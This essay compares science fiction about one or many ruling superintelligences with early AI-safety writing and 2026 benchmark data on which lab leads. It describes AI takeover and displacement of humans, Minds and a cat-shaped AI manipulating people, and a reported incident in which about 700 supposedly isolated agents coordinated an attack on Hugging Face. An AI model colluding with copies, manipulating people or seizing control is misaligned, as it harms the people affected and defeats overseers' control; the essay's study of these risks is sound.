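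In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs argues that the Minds hold all the power in the Culture. They watch everybody to make sure that people are content, although they appear to stop if somebody asks. They also invented Marain, the language most citizens speak, which is supposed to shape its speakers' thoughts in approved directions. In *The Player of Games*, the game player Gurgeh spends a long time speaking the language of the cruel Empire of Azad, and a drone notices his character changing. He begins to play in the Culture's style only after he has spoken some Marain again. If the Minds designed the language in which citizens think about them, the citizens' contentment is weaker evidence that the Minds deserve to rule.

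Jacobs also doubts that the Minds know best. Before the events of *Look to Windward*, Contact had secretly encouraged a movement for equality among the Chelgrians, who lived under a strict caste system. This led to a civil war that killed billions of them. Jacobs says that either Banks was careless or even a Mind can't predict how people will behave in a conflict. He prefers the second explanation, and suspects that the Minds are good mainly at managing people who speak their language and take their drugs.

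Heath calls the system a "benevolent technocracy" and worries more about what it leaves for humans to do. The machines make all the important decisions, so people have only games, parties and the good works Contact lets them join. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in his essay "Amputation of Destiny". Heath also quotes a politician in *Use of Weapons* (1990) who suspects the Culture believes machines should run every civilisation and adds, "Fewer people want that."

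Gillis, an anarchist, complains on Human Iterations that even though the Culture has no government, its humans, drones and Minds form a hierarchy, because nobody ever moves up. With trillions of people and almost unlimited technology, many should have turned themselves into Minds, but the novels never mention one who has. He also objects that everything depends on the Minds' built-in fondness for humans. Banks gives several reasons why they don't edit it out, but none satisfies Gillis, who puts it down to conservatism and laziness.

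His point about people becoming Minds is strong, because becoming one would be the most direct way for the governed to join the government. His complaint about fondness is riskier. A Mind that questioned everything it cared about might come to care about humans for better reasons, or it might decide they weren't worth the trouble. People who can't defend themselves against a Mind have good reason to hope it is conservative about changing what it cares about.

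Norman offers the fullest defence. He agrees that the Minds perform the functions of a state, including health care, defence and total surveillance, so smoothly that people hardly notice. He admits that the surveillance would suit a tyrant, but he thinks this state interferes very little. His example is a quarrel over cable cars in *Look to Windward*. Bregan Latrey wants to build a line across a wilderness on the Masaq' Orbital. The Mind at the hub won't build it, because it designed the place as a wilderness, but it lends him manufacturing capacity and design time, and he finds volunteers. Opponents begin taking down his work. The inhabitants then hold a long series of votes, some about who should get to vote. Latrey wins, on condition that he never does it anywhere else, and the Mind accepts a result it would not have chosen.

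The pylon example carries some weight, because Prime Intellect could not have let people run a risk that it thought it should prevent. But a few pylons in a wilderness threaten no one, least of all the Mind. Banks says that anyone may propose a ballot on any issue, so in principle the people of Masaq' could vote to replace the hub. He also says that a hub or a similar machine usually carries out the results, so such a vote would bind the Mind only if it agreed to go.

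Many Minds make this much less frightening. An unhappy citizen can move to another ship, join the Peace faction or leave the Culture altogether, though that means giving up its technology. A cruel Mind would soon lose its passengers and friends, and other Minds might well come to the rescue. Nobody in CelestAI's Equestria has any of these options. But the options help much less against a fault that all the Minds share. If each generation of Minds were slightly less fond of humans than the one before, moving to another ship wouldn't help, and only the Minds themselves would have the power to correct the drift.

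## Stross's Eschaton and Accelerando: one hands-off ruler and a crowd of hostile minds

Banks's Minds look after people partly because they like them. Charles Stross's superintelligences mostly lack that affection, and he has imagined both a single ruler and a crowd of them. In *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004), a machine called the Eschaton could overrule everybody, yet people carry on with their own governments and wars. In *Accelerando* (2005), nobody is in charge, and humans lose almost everything.

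Stross, a British writer who had worked as a pharmacist and then as a programmer, wrote the two settings over much the same years. He said on 4 November 2003, in the online discussion *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), that they have no connection. They make a good comparison because the difference between them doesn't come from a change of author or period.

### The one forbidden technology

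The Eschaton emerges in the late twenty-first century, so quickly that humanity didn't know until afterwards, according to Strange Horizons. Nine-tenths of Earth's people vanish overnight. After a period of chaos, those who remain find that they can do without a government and that machines able to make almost anything have ended scarcity. (Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) gives this history but credits it to *Accelerando*.) The missing people are alive on distant planets, each group with just enough equipment to start a new society.

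The Eschaton leaves everyone a message saying that it is not a god, that it is descended from humans, and that it exists in their future. It forbids them, with an unspecified threat ("Or else"), to violate causality "within my historic light cone", meaning the region of the past from which events could have affected the Eschaton.

Time travel is possible in these novels because people have faster-than-light ships. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Suppose Earth sends an instantaneous message to a ship ten light-years away, receding at half the speed of light. By the ship's reckoning, the present moment on Earth is five years before Earth sent the message. If the ship sends a reply that is instantaneous by that reckoning, the reply reaches Earth five years before Earth sent the original message. A civilisation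 with faster-than-light travel therefore has most of what it needs to change the past.

Time travel is the one technology that lets a weak society threaten the Eschaton. The Eschaton is far more advanced than humanity and could defeat any human fleet, but it can't fight back if somebody alters history so that nobody ever creates it.

It seems to have followed the rule even when it moved people. According to Blogcritics, the colonists went back one year in time for every light-year they travelled from Earth. A colony a hundred light-years away began a hundred years before its people disappeared. Its first light reached Earth at the moment they left, so nobody on Earth could have seen the colony in time to prevent the departure.

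### How the Eschaton enforces its rule

In *Singularity Sky*, the New Republic is a repressive state that bans nearly all advanced technology except what it needs for interstellar war. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, arrives at one of the Republic's colonies, Rochard's World, and offers the inhabitants machines that can build almost anything in return for information and entertainment. The old order collapses. The New Republic sends a fleet, which plans to loop through time and arrive soon after the Festival did. It thinks this plan exploits a loophole in the Eschaton's rules.

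The plan is militarily hopeless because the fleet is no match for the Festival. It is also likely to provoke the Eschaton into retaliating against the New Republic, which Glenn (2021), in *Best 2003 Adventures (3)*, expects would be devastating. Rachel Mansour, a diplomat from Earth, travels with the fleet to talk its officers out of the plan. Martin Springfield, an engineer on the flagship, secretly works for the Eschaton. He introduces an error into the drive so that the fleet arrives later than intended and breaks no rule.

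The Eschaton has a threat that everybody knows about, and agents who try to keep it from having to act on that threat. The threat alone isn't enough, because the New Republic's leaders are proud and badly informed. If the Eschaton carried it out, many other people would die with them, including subjects who had no say in the plan.

### Why politics stays plural

The rule covers so little that almost any kind of society can obey it. Earth has little government, the New Republic has an emperor, and in the second book the ReMastered, whom Stross called "space nazi types", are trying to conquer their neighbours. The Eschaton doesn't help any of these societies or stop them for being cruel. The Festival also comes and goes freely, though its visit affects Rochard's World more than most invasions would.

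This is close to Bostrom's singleton that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A publisher's blurb for *Timelike Diplomacy* on Risingshadow describes the Eschaton as a being that "essentially rules the universe". That seems fair on the power test, since it scattered most of humanity among the stars in one night and nobody could stop it. But Bostrom's example provides basic security for the people under it, whereas the Eschaton cares only about its own security. *Iron Sunrise* begins with somebody blowing up the sun of an inhabited colony. The Eschaton ends the race for time machines but lets other arms races continue, although a singleton is supposed to end those too.

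So the colonies have different governments, and their people are free, only because the Eschaton is indifferent to how they live. No treaty protects this arrangement, and the colonies' governments couldn't defend it. If the Eschaton decided that elections or warships endangered its past, it could forbid those as well.

It is less clear whether the Eschaton could keep its position forever. *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross* (elfs, 2007) describes the second book as setting up a continuing battle between the Eschaton and a would-be rival, the "unborn god" that the ReMastered want to create. The original message didn't forbid building a second superintelligence. If the ReMastered succeeded, the Eschaton would have to fight an equal or share the galaxy with it, and the singleton might prove temporary.

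### Why there is no third book

Stross stopped the Eschaton series after *Iron Sunrise* and never wrote the outcome. *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), a reader's notes on the two books, reports that he stopped because, according to his article on *Iron Sunrise*, he had painted himself into a corner. This account is second-hand and doesn't say what the problem was.

The Eschaton's own powers could easily cause that kind of trouble. A 2018 review on Goodreads describes the Eschaton as able to break causality at will and to communicate with its past and future selves. An enemy would have to surprise a being that may already know what the enemy will do. A writer can avoid this problem once or twice by keeping the Eschaton offstage, but a story about a war between two such beings would have to put it at the centre.

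On 1 November 2003 Stross called the Eschaton "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity". He saw the singularity as an obstacle for anyone writing space opera, and inventing the Eschaton let him get around it. It also let him have faster-than-light ships without paradoxes. He wanted to use the New Republic to attack a kind of conservatism that denies people's equal worth, and he modelled its fleet on the Russian one that sailed to disaster at Tsushima in 1904–05. When somebody asked him the next day how plausible he meant his futures to be, he answered on 3 November that *Singularity Sky* was "not very" plausible.

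The Eschaton serves the same purpose in Stross's fiction as the zones do in Vinge's. Stross needed a ruler that would leave the New Republic alone until it tried to change the past, so the Eschaton's restraint is weak evidence of what a real singleton would do.

### Companies that wake up

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) has no such ruler and no single breakthrough. It follows the Macx family through nine linked stories, each set roughly a decade after the last. Manfred Macx gives away business ideas in a near-future Amsterdam, and his daughter Amber later rules a small state around Jupiter. Their robot cat, Aineko, gets smarter with each upgrade.

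The minds in the first story are hardly frightening. One telephones Manfred in bad English, claims to be the former KGB, and asks for help defecting. It panics when he suggests that it copy itself onto a public network, because it doesn't want to lose its autonomy. These minds turn out to be uploaded lobsters, and by the third story they are running an asteroid mine.

Stross measures progress by the total computing power of the solar system relative to its mass. This makes a first-mover lead hard to picture, because the growth is spread over everybody's hardware. By the fourth decade of the century, a thousand trillion processors surround the human population. Each has about a tenth of a human brain's processing power, but together they have ten thousand times that of all human brains, and their number doubles about every eight months.

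Companies are among the first new minds to matter. In the opening story, the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their lawyers and create, sell and dissolve subsidiaries faster than a tax demand can reach them. A company already has many of a person's legal rights, and once its decisions are automatic, it can exercise those rights without a human. By the sixth story, "self-aware corporations" have displaced humans as the dominant species, and a group of energy brokers has taken Mercury apart for raw material. A later human settlement makes it a crime to form a limited company.

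The crowd maintains a rough order for some decades. The former World Health Organization stops a million outbreaks of runaway self-copying machines from spreading, and eight in ten people join the new civilisation in some form. The middle of the book gives some encouragement to anyone who hopes that defensive technology and a balance of power could keep a world of many AIs habitable.

### Economics 2.0 and the Vile Offspring

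Then Economics 2.0, a set of resource-allocation algorithms that work better than markets, makes capitalism obsolete. To participate properly, a person must have their mind altered so drastically that they are no longer human. Those who refuse keep the old system, Economics 1.0, with money and jobs, and are advised never to sign a contract with anything that runs the new one.

Humans can lose almost all of their share of the world's wealth without anyone robbing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they begin with half of all wealth and theirs grows by 2 per cent a year, while everybody else's doubles every year. After ten years the humans are about a fifth richer, but they own just over a tenth of one per cent of the total. Stross's refugees on Saturn are in this position. According to their orientation leaflet, their society is richer than any they have heard of, but it is a "poverty-stricken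 backwater" beside its neighbours.

Humans' comparative poverty becomes fatal when richer minds want the land they live on. The Vile Offspring, as humans call the latest post-human minds, run on shells of tiny computers around the sun, and they are building more shells out of the planets. The shells block so much sunlight that plants on Earth begin to starve. The Offspring will soon need Earth too, to fill a gap. They are less openly hostile to people than earlier generations were, and they seem to want the planet only for its atoms.

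The owners of the last unconverted planet could demand a high price for it only if somebody enforced their property rights against the buyer. No one in *Accelerando* can do this, and humans would struggle even to understand the offer. A single ruler who cared about Earth could have protected it, but one sentimental post-human among many couldn't, because the others would take Earth's matter and outgrow the one who held back. This is Bostrom's worry about which traits competition rewards.

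But a single mind could have done the same damage. CelestAI also turns Earth into hardware, waiting only for the last man to die. Competition also leaves no one who could decide otherwise. Manfred expects something like this from the start. Bayesian Investor (2005) picked out his remark that humans will soon be obsolete "as economic units" and that he hopes to make everybody rich before then.

Humans who survive do so by moving away from the advanced minds. Millions live beneath continent-sized balloons in Saturn's atmosphere, and some later settle around a brown dwarf, a dim failed star that nothing powerful seems to want. In the novel, advanced minds stay close to their own sun because communication is fastest there. A probe would take years to reach another star, and by then the economy that sent it would have changed beyond recognition.

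*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a LessWrong post, recommends the book to people who expect many AIs to coexist, but doubts that coexistence would protect anyone, since a single expansionist mind would threaten every refuge. One commenter pointed out that investors with short horizons could still pay for a distant claim by selling it along a chain of buyers, who each need to look only slightly ahead. These objections are strong because the refugees' safety depends on every advanced mind in the region staying home, much as Vinge's galaxy depends on every Power moving on.

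### How far Stross stands behind *Accelerando*

By early October 2025, Stross had written in the comments on that post that the book was much less optimistic than its readers thought, and that humans can't survive the future it describes. The narrator is Aineko, a superhuman AI that looks like a cat because that makes people easier to manipulate, and the "survivors" in the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons.

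The text supports part of this. The narrator calls the reader "little tapeworm" and human settlement an infestation, which is how a cat with a low opinion of people might talk. Aineko also runs the human city on Saturn, so the refugees depend on it well before the end. But Stross also said that most of humanity is dead by chapter eight, and the text doesn't support that. In that chapter the narrator puts the population at six billion or sixty billion, depending on who is counted, and says most people with bodies still live on Earth. Stross was speaking twenty years later and may have remembered the book as grimmer than it is. If he is right about the simulations, the last humans live under one mind's complete control in a universe with no single ruler.

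He has never offered the book as a firm forecast. On 3 November 2003, while still writing the novel, he called it "a bit more rigorous" than *Singularity Sky* because it started closer to the present, and predicted that it would be obsolete by the time he finished. He said he couldn't predict the future but could try to invent a plausible one. Vinge, who admired Stross's courage in writing the book, told Lightspeed in about 2011 that Stross no longer claimed the chapters set around the 2070s were accurate.

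His later remarks are more skeptical. In June 2008, Canavan (2008) quoted him complaining that writers had turned the singularity into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". On 11 November 2023, in a passage on Willison's page *5 posts tagged "charlie-stross"*, he said of science fiction authors that "we're entertainers", not futurists, and accused technology billionaires of mistaking dystopias for plans. In the 2025 comments he dismissed current AI as a hype bubble that would burst within months, but it had not burst a year later. He also described the belief in a coming singularity as Christianity rebuilt without God.

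His doubts about his own forecast don't refute the argument about Economics 2.0, though. That argument depends only on there being minds that outcompete people and nobody able to protect the losers.

### One or many, flourishing or displaced

The table below sorts the stories by the number of controlling minds and by what happens to people. Humans count as flourishing if most of them can live roughly as they would choose, and as displaced if most are dead, driven out or under a rule they would reject. Each of the four cells contains at least one story, so neither can be inferred from the other. Only two placements seem safe from dispute, both of stories in which nearly everyone dies.

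| | Humans flourish | Humans displaced |
|---|---|---|
| One mind | The Eschaton novels (disputed: people lost their homes overnight, and the ruler doesn't protect them). *Friendship is Optimal* and its spin-offs (disputed: readers disagree about whether life in Equestria is good, and CelestAI destroys many aliens). | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". The *Colossus* books (disputed: the Martians can switch Colossus off, and it ends as a guardian). *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (disputed: most people get whatever they ask for, and the machine may have fallen). |
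| Many minds | The Culture novels (disputed: shared values may make the Minds one agency, and humans can't remove them). *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *The Children of the Sky* (disputed: Countermeasure ruins many worlds, and somebody may have made the Zones). *A Deepness in the Sky* (disputed: its many powers are human, and some keep slaves). | "Passages in the Void". *Accelerando* (disputed: the last humans may be thriving around a brown dwarf, or may be simulations run by one mind). |

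## What decides the number of minds in each story, and what that is worth as evidence

Across the stories, the authors give at least seven reasons why control ends up with one mind or with many. Each reason depends on an assumption about the real world that a reader can examine separately from the plot.

### How one mind comes out on top

Prime Intellect takes over because it works out a new physics in under a minute. For that to happen outside a novel, nature must contain an unknown effect strong enough to defeat every existing weapon, and a mind must be able to exploit it with almost no experiments or factories. The closest historical case is nuclear fission. Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of it in December 1938, and the United States needed an enormous industrial effort to explode a bomb by July 1945. For the next four years it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it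 never used them to take control of the others. A superintelligence would presumably need less time for the theory, but much of the wartime effort went into separating isotopes and running reactors, and it isn't obvious how much better thinking could have shortened that work.

CelestAI relies on a fixed goal that makes every rival a threat. Iceman has to assume that an advanced AI would keep one goal for decades and always have a use for more matter, and also that the leader could find all its rivals while they were weak. The last assumption concerns the state of the field more than the nature of the machine. (The Blight loses because one freighter gets away.)

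Colossus and AM become single rulers by fusion, which requires machines built by enemies to trust each other more than their builders did. Jones and Ellison take this for granted, but it has some plausibility. Governments can't read each other's intentions, whereas two programs might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly design a successor whose goals are a compromise between their own. Whether anything could reliably read goals from such code is an open question, and today's developers can't do it with their own models. Unlike the other two routes, fusion doesn't require one machine to be ahead of the rest. Evenly matched machines may have more reason to merge than a strong one and a weak one, since neither can expect to win a fight.

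(Stross keeps the Eschaton's rise offstage, so he never has to choose a route for it.)

### How many minds stay many

Vinge's zones require a law of nature that limits intelligence by location, and nobody has any evidence of one. The closest known limit is the speed of light, which restricts how far apart the parts of a mind can be and still think together. A signal needs at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A mind spread over several stars would therefore be several minds for most purposes. They could still want the same things, and if they always supported each other they would amount to one power.

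Distance and mobility protect Banks's ships, assuming that people who flee can take their whole economy with them and that nobody can catch them. This may be reasonable for a civilisation that already lives in space, but on Earth the most advanced AI runs in data centres that can't move and that depend on somebody else's power lines. Banks's argument also works only if control is already divided when the ships leave. If one group had taken over the planet first, all the ships would leave under its orders.

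The Culture's members also share values and enforce them on one another. For this to work, the builders must give the earliest AIs good values, each generation must pass them on more or less intact, and the majority must notice a defector in time, although nobody noticed the *Sleeper Service*'s secret fleet. This mechanism requires more of the builders than any of the others, because distance and physical limits would work whatever the machines wanted.

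In *Accelerando*, competition keeps the number of minds high. Stross assumes that improvements spread about as fast as anyone makes them, so no competitor gets far ahead. He also assumes that no group of competitors combines against the rest.

A mind with a big lead becomes the single ruler only if it wants to use that lead and can reach its rivals. The minds of *Accelerando* never get the lead, most of Vinge's Powers lose interest in using it, and Banks's ships stay out of reach. Any one of these is enough to prevent a single ruler, at least for a time.

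### What a plot needs

A less flattering explanation for the number of minds in a story is that the author needed that number for the plot. A plot needs unresolved disputes, and an all-powerful mind that cares about the outcome can settle any of them. A writer with only one such mind can save its takeover for the end, as Iceman does, or make its defects the subject, as Williams does. A writer who wants a series should include rivals. If this is right, the number of minds in a book reflects the kind of book it is at least as much as what its author expects to happen.

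Vinge told Blaschke in 2003 that in hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, he could often see where the author had introduced something to keep the background intelligible. Superhuman minds haven't arrived yet, or they are "forcibly held offstage", or something else constrains them, so that the author can still tell a story about "human-size characters".

Several of these works fit this pattern. The Culture series ran for ten books, and the Culture always had neighbours to come into conflict with. Jones let Colossus win in his first book, then needed to bring in Martians for the sequels. Stross gave the Eschaton a would-be rival in the second book of his series and abandoned the series soon afterwards.

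Other stories don't fit. Ellison's opens more than a century after AM has won, and it still has plenty of conflict. Several writers have set new stories in the world of *Friendship is Optimal*, although readers already know how it ends. *Accelerando* has many minds and no sequel, though Stross built it from nine linked stories, so it is partly a series already. The Eschaton is the only one of its kind, yet it appears in two books. The Minds of the Culture are a clear exception to Vinge's remark, since they are the main characters of *Excession*. Banks can use them this way because he gives them grudges and embarrassments that a human reader can follow.

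So the storytelling argument needs amending. A plot doesn't need a second superintelligence, only some question that no superintelligence has already settled. The Eschaton ignores most wars, AM can't prevent its captives from killing one another, and CelestAI has to wait for people to agree. Each author can keep a single ruler by limiting what it does. This suggests that fiction is biased less towards any particular number of minds than towards minds that leave humans something to decide, which real superintelligences might not do.

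Storytelling also favours some routes over others. Bostrom thought that broad support for a singleton might build gradually as people saw that they couldn't solve certain problems without one. He also thought that "enlightened resistance" might stop a singleton from forming if its costs and risks outweighed its benefits. No author here has governments create a single ruler by treaty. Deliberate resistance to one is almost as rare, although the Homomda in Banks do help the Culture's enemies for that reason. Diplomats would consider both possibilities early on, but years of committee meetings are hard to turn into a good novel.

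### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He replied that he tried to avoid "generalizing from fictional evidence", which he explains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected to write fiction.

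The essay is partly about bias. Even a careful science fiction writer is a storyteller first. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. That may be much more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't make an entertaining film.

Yudkowsky thinks it isn't enough for readers to correct for a story's bias, because a story has no probabilities in it. A character can be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" and has to choose one future and fill in every detail. He parodies a story with probabilities, in which the hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying an ordinary crowbar when boarding an alien ship.

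A story that detailed needs a lot of evidence to support it. Yudkowsky calls the future of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of remaining possibilities, so a 100-bit proposition is one among about 10³⁰. It takes 98 bits to narrow these to four, and only a handful more to become nearly certain of one of them. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the right possibility to ask about, and a person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

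"One mind or many?" is a much broader question, and asking it assumes far less than a hundred bits of detail without evidence. People assume much more when they answer it with a character. CelestAI comes with a particular kind of goal, a lone builder with a long head start, weak competitors, a way of uploading minds and many other details. If six such details each had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before, all six together would have a chance of about 12 per cent. Even if CelestAI's details were wrong, a single ruler with none of its habits could still emerge.

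Yudkowsky also worries that people remember fiction as if it were history. They bring up the *Terminator* films as if the events had happened on another planet, though hardly anyone believes the films are a prophecy. He caught himself doing the same thing when somebody argued that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to increase intelligence much. The evidence was Tunç Blumenthal, a traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who came from the most advanced period and wasn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

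He did not conclude that novels are worthless as evidence. One could say that Vinge *chose* to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not include his best forecast, and give that choice "an appropriate weight". For the number of minds, that weight is small. Suppose that authors who expect one ruler depict a single ruler in 60 per cent of their novels, and that authors who expect many still do so in 50 per cent of theirs because it suits the plot. A reader who thought an author equally likely to expect one ruler or many should, after reading a one-ruler novel, put the chance that the author expects one at about 55 per cent. The author's opinion, in turn, is only indirect evidence about the future. Vinge and Stross have both said in interviews that they shaped their settings to make the stories possible, which lowers the weight further.

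Some people thought this sort of caution had gone too far. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, quotes a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who complained that "hard-core futurists" had started dismissing all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The post names Yudkowsky as one of the people he had in mind. That is unfair to the 2007 essay, given what it concedes about Vinge. But the essay does end by calling remembered fictions "the deadliest convenience of all", because they stop people from using their own imaginations, and it barely discusses what stories might be good for.

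A story can help test a claim that something *must* happen, or *can't*. The Eschaton, however unlikely, is a counterexample to the claim that a machine able to overrule everyone would have to run everyone's lives. A story can also expose an unnoticed assumption. Williams points out that a rule against letting humans come to harm leaves open who counts as human and what the machine should do about everyone else. Vinge imagines winners who stop caring about what they have won, a possibility that the usual argument for a first-mover lead leaves out. None of these points depends on how likely the story is, and each can be restated as an ordinary argument without the characters.

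This defence of fiction has two limits. A story that readers find coherent may still be impossible, as Vinge's zones very likely are, so its apparent coherence shows only that nobody has spotted a contradiction. The author also decides what happens, so Caroline's speech brings down Prime Intellect because Williams wrote that it did, and a reader caught up in the scene may not notice how weak some of her reasoning is. A point taken from fiction therefore needs at least as much checking as one from an essay, and probably more, because an essayist can't make a bad argument seem to work by having a character accept it.

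### Who is ahead now

Most of the seven assumptions are hard to check against anything that exists. The one behind *Accelerando*, that improvements spread quickly among competitors, is easier to check because, if it is true, the lead in AI should keep changing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a 2026 data insight, it measured how long each leading model had held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch counted any rise in the top score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen several of these leads.

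The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That is true if one counts models, but several of them overtook an older model from the same company. In Epoch AI's own list of record-setting models, the lead passes from one company to another only nine times in the same period. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setters from September 2024 onwards, and it had three unbroken leads of about six or seven months each. Epoch AI also found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. The lead therefore looks more or less lasting depending on whether one counts models, companies or countries.

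The contest was still close in the autumn of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for the top score at 169, with Google's best model at 166. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that three-point gap is about eleven weeks of progress. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it about a week later, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*.

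The economist DeLong writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over the rest really has shrunk from 26 per cent to 6, then "we are not in 'winner-take-all' land any more." The percentages don't mean much, because the index has no natural zero. His conclusion still seems reasonable for the market for AI models, but it would be a mistake to extend it to superintelligence.

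People still direct the work that produces these models, and competitors hire from one another, read the same papers and buy similar chips. In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress would depend on how capable the AI already was. In the toy calculation at the start, where each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before, a seven-week lead barely matters for the first year. But by the time the leader's ability has doubled six times, that of a rival seven weeks behind has doubled only three times, so the leader is eight times as able. If the lead had changed hands often before the explosion, that would only make it harder to guess who would be ahead when it started.

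The index could also miss the start. Epoch dates each lead from a model's release, so it can't count what a company is running in private. The model with the top overall score also isn't always the best at the skill that matters most for building better AI. When GPT-6 Astra first led the index, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software, as Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

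The figures do count against one part of *Friendship is Optimal*, in which CelestAI could wipe out her competition by deleting one researcher's work and recruiting the few people who understood it. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and keep, were on average only four months behind the best closed ones. A would-be CelestAI would find it harder to suppress her rivals, because there would be copies of nearly current systems on computers all over the world. This doesn't rule out fusion, which a close race may even make easier.

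### One model, many copies

Epoch counts a model once, however many copies of it are running. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published for METR in August 2026, covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Redwood Research's account of the investigation, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

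If agents like these are copies of one model, they could be counted as one agent or as many. About 500 of them, or two-fifths, stayed out of the attack, which is a reason to count them as many. But 700 ended up on the same side when nobody had meant them to meet, which suggests they have something in common with a single agent. For polarity, whether copies always do the same thing matters less than whether they would back one another in a dispute with people or with another company's model. Prime Intellect's billions of copies do back one another, because each answers to a copy above it. Copies without such a hierarchy might side together because they want the same things, or they might compete as readily as strangers. An attack that most of the agents joined can't show which is more likely, because that would require watching copies whose tasks set them against each other.

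## The stories in early writing on superintelligence, 1993 to 2014

A plot may be poor evidence about the future and still shape how readers imagine it. Many of the first people to work on making advanced AI safe read science fiction and argued about it online, so they may have got the idea of a single ruling machine from a novel. Publication dates can rule out some novels as sources, but showing that someone borrowed the idea requires more evidence, preferably a citation or the borrower's own account.

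Four texts from the period bear directly on whether there would be one superintelligence or many. Eliezer Yudkowsky was defending his Sysop Scenario by 2000 and set it out in full in 2001. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote an essay in 2004 about two kinds of ruling AI. In late 2008 Yudkowsky wrote one post answering the economist Robin Hanson and another about Banks's Culture. The table compares their dates with those of the fiction.

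| Fiction | When readers could get it | Too late to influence |
|---|---|---|
| The Culture novels | From 1987 | None of the four |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | 1992 | None of the four |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | 2002, though Williams wrote it in 1994 | The Sysop Scenario |
| The Eschaton novels | 2003 and 2004 | The Sysop Scenario |
| *Accelerando* | 2005, with its first story out in 2001 | The Sysop Scenario |
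| *Friendship is Optimal* | 2012 | All four |

### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit whose name includes Vinge's term "singularity". Yudkowsky (2001) set out the institute's early method in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length plan for a benevolent AI. He advises newcomers to read an essay of his own, some of Vinge's books, or anything else that conveys how large the step from human to slightly more than human would be. He thinks it would be as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

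An appendix recommends ten works of fiction, none by Banks. *A Fire Upon the Deep* comes first, and Yudkowsky singles out its first seven pages, adding that the rest is slower but still important. The opening pages describe the birth of the Blight, a mind that outgrows its makers before they notice. The many Powers, and the reasons none of them rules, come later in the book.

So Yudkowsky acknowledges a debt to Vinge for the general idea of the Singularity, that is, how big the change would be and how little anyone could foresee beyond it. He doesn't credit Vinge with a view on whether there would be one superintelligence or many, which is unsurprising because Vinge's 1993 essay leaves the question open. Yudkowsky had also seen Vinge decline to settle it in a 1998 email discussion. Two of Yudkowsky's posts are among the fifteen that Finney and colleagues contributed to the selection from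 that discussion, and they appear between Vinge's first reply and his last.

Vinge's monster, the Blight, did enter the vocabulary. In June 2002 Eugen Leitl, a persistent critic, told Yudkowsky that any self-improving AI that took off was "defaulted for Blight", meaning that it would be hostile unless somebody prevented it. Yudkowsky (2002) disputed the word "defaulted" in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*. In the novel the Blight is also one Power among many, but that played no part in this exchange.

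### The Sysop Scenario

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer and can override its users. Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a Friendly AI that runs the matter of the Solar System, and later of all human space, much as an operating system runs a computer. He reached the idea by arguing against a novel that is not in the table.

In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, most people are minds running on computers. They live in polises, machines perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of citizens or more. Nobody rules the polises, and they are at peace. Yudkowsky admired the book but thought Egan had skipped the question of why there was peace, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

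His argument depends on whether attack or defence wins at the limits of technology, which he thought could go either way. If attack wins and every new superintelligence sets up its own polis, most may be good, and a few may be selfish but keep to themselves. Sooner or later, though, one will be an aggressor, and it will swallow everybody who isn't already behind another superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

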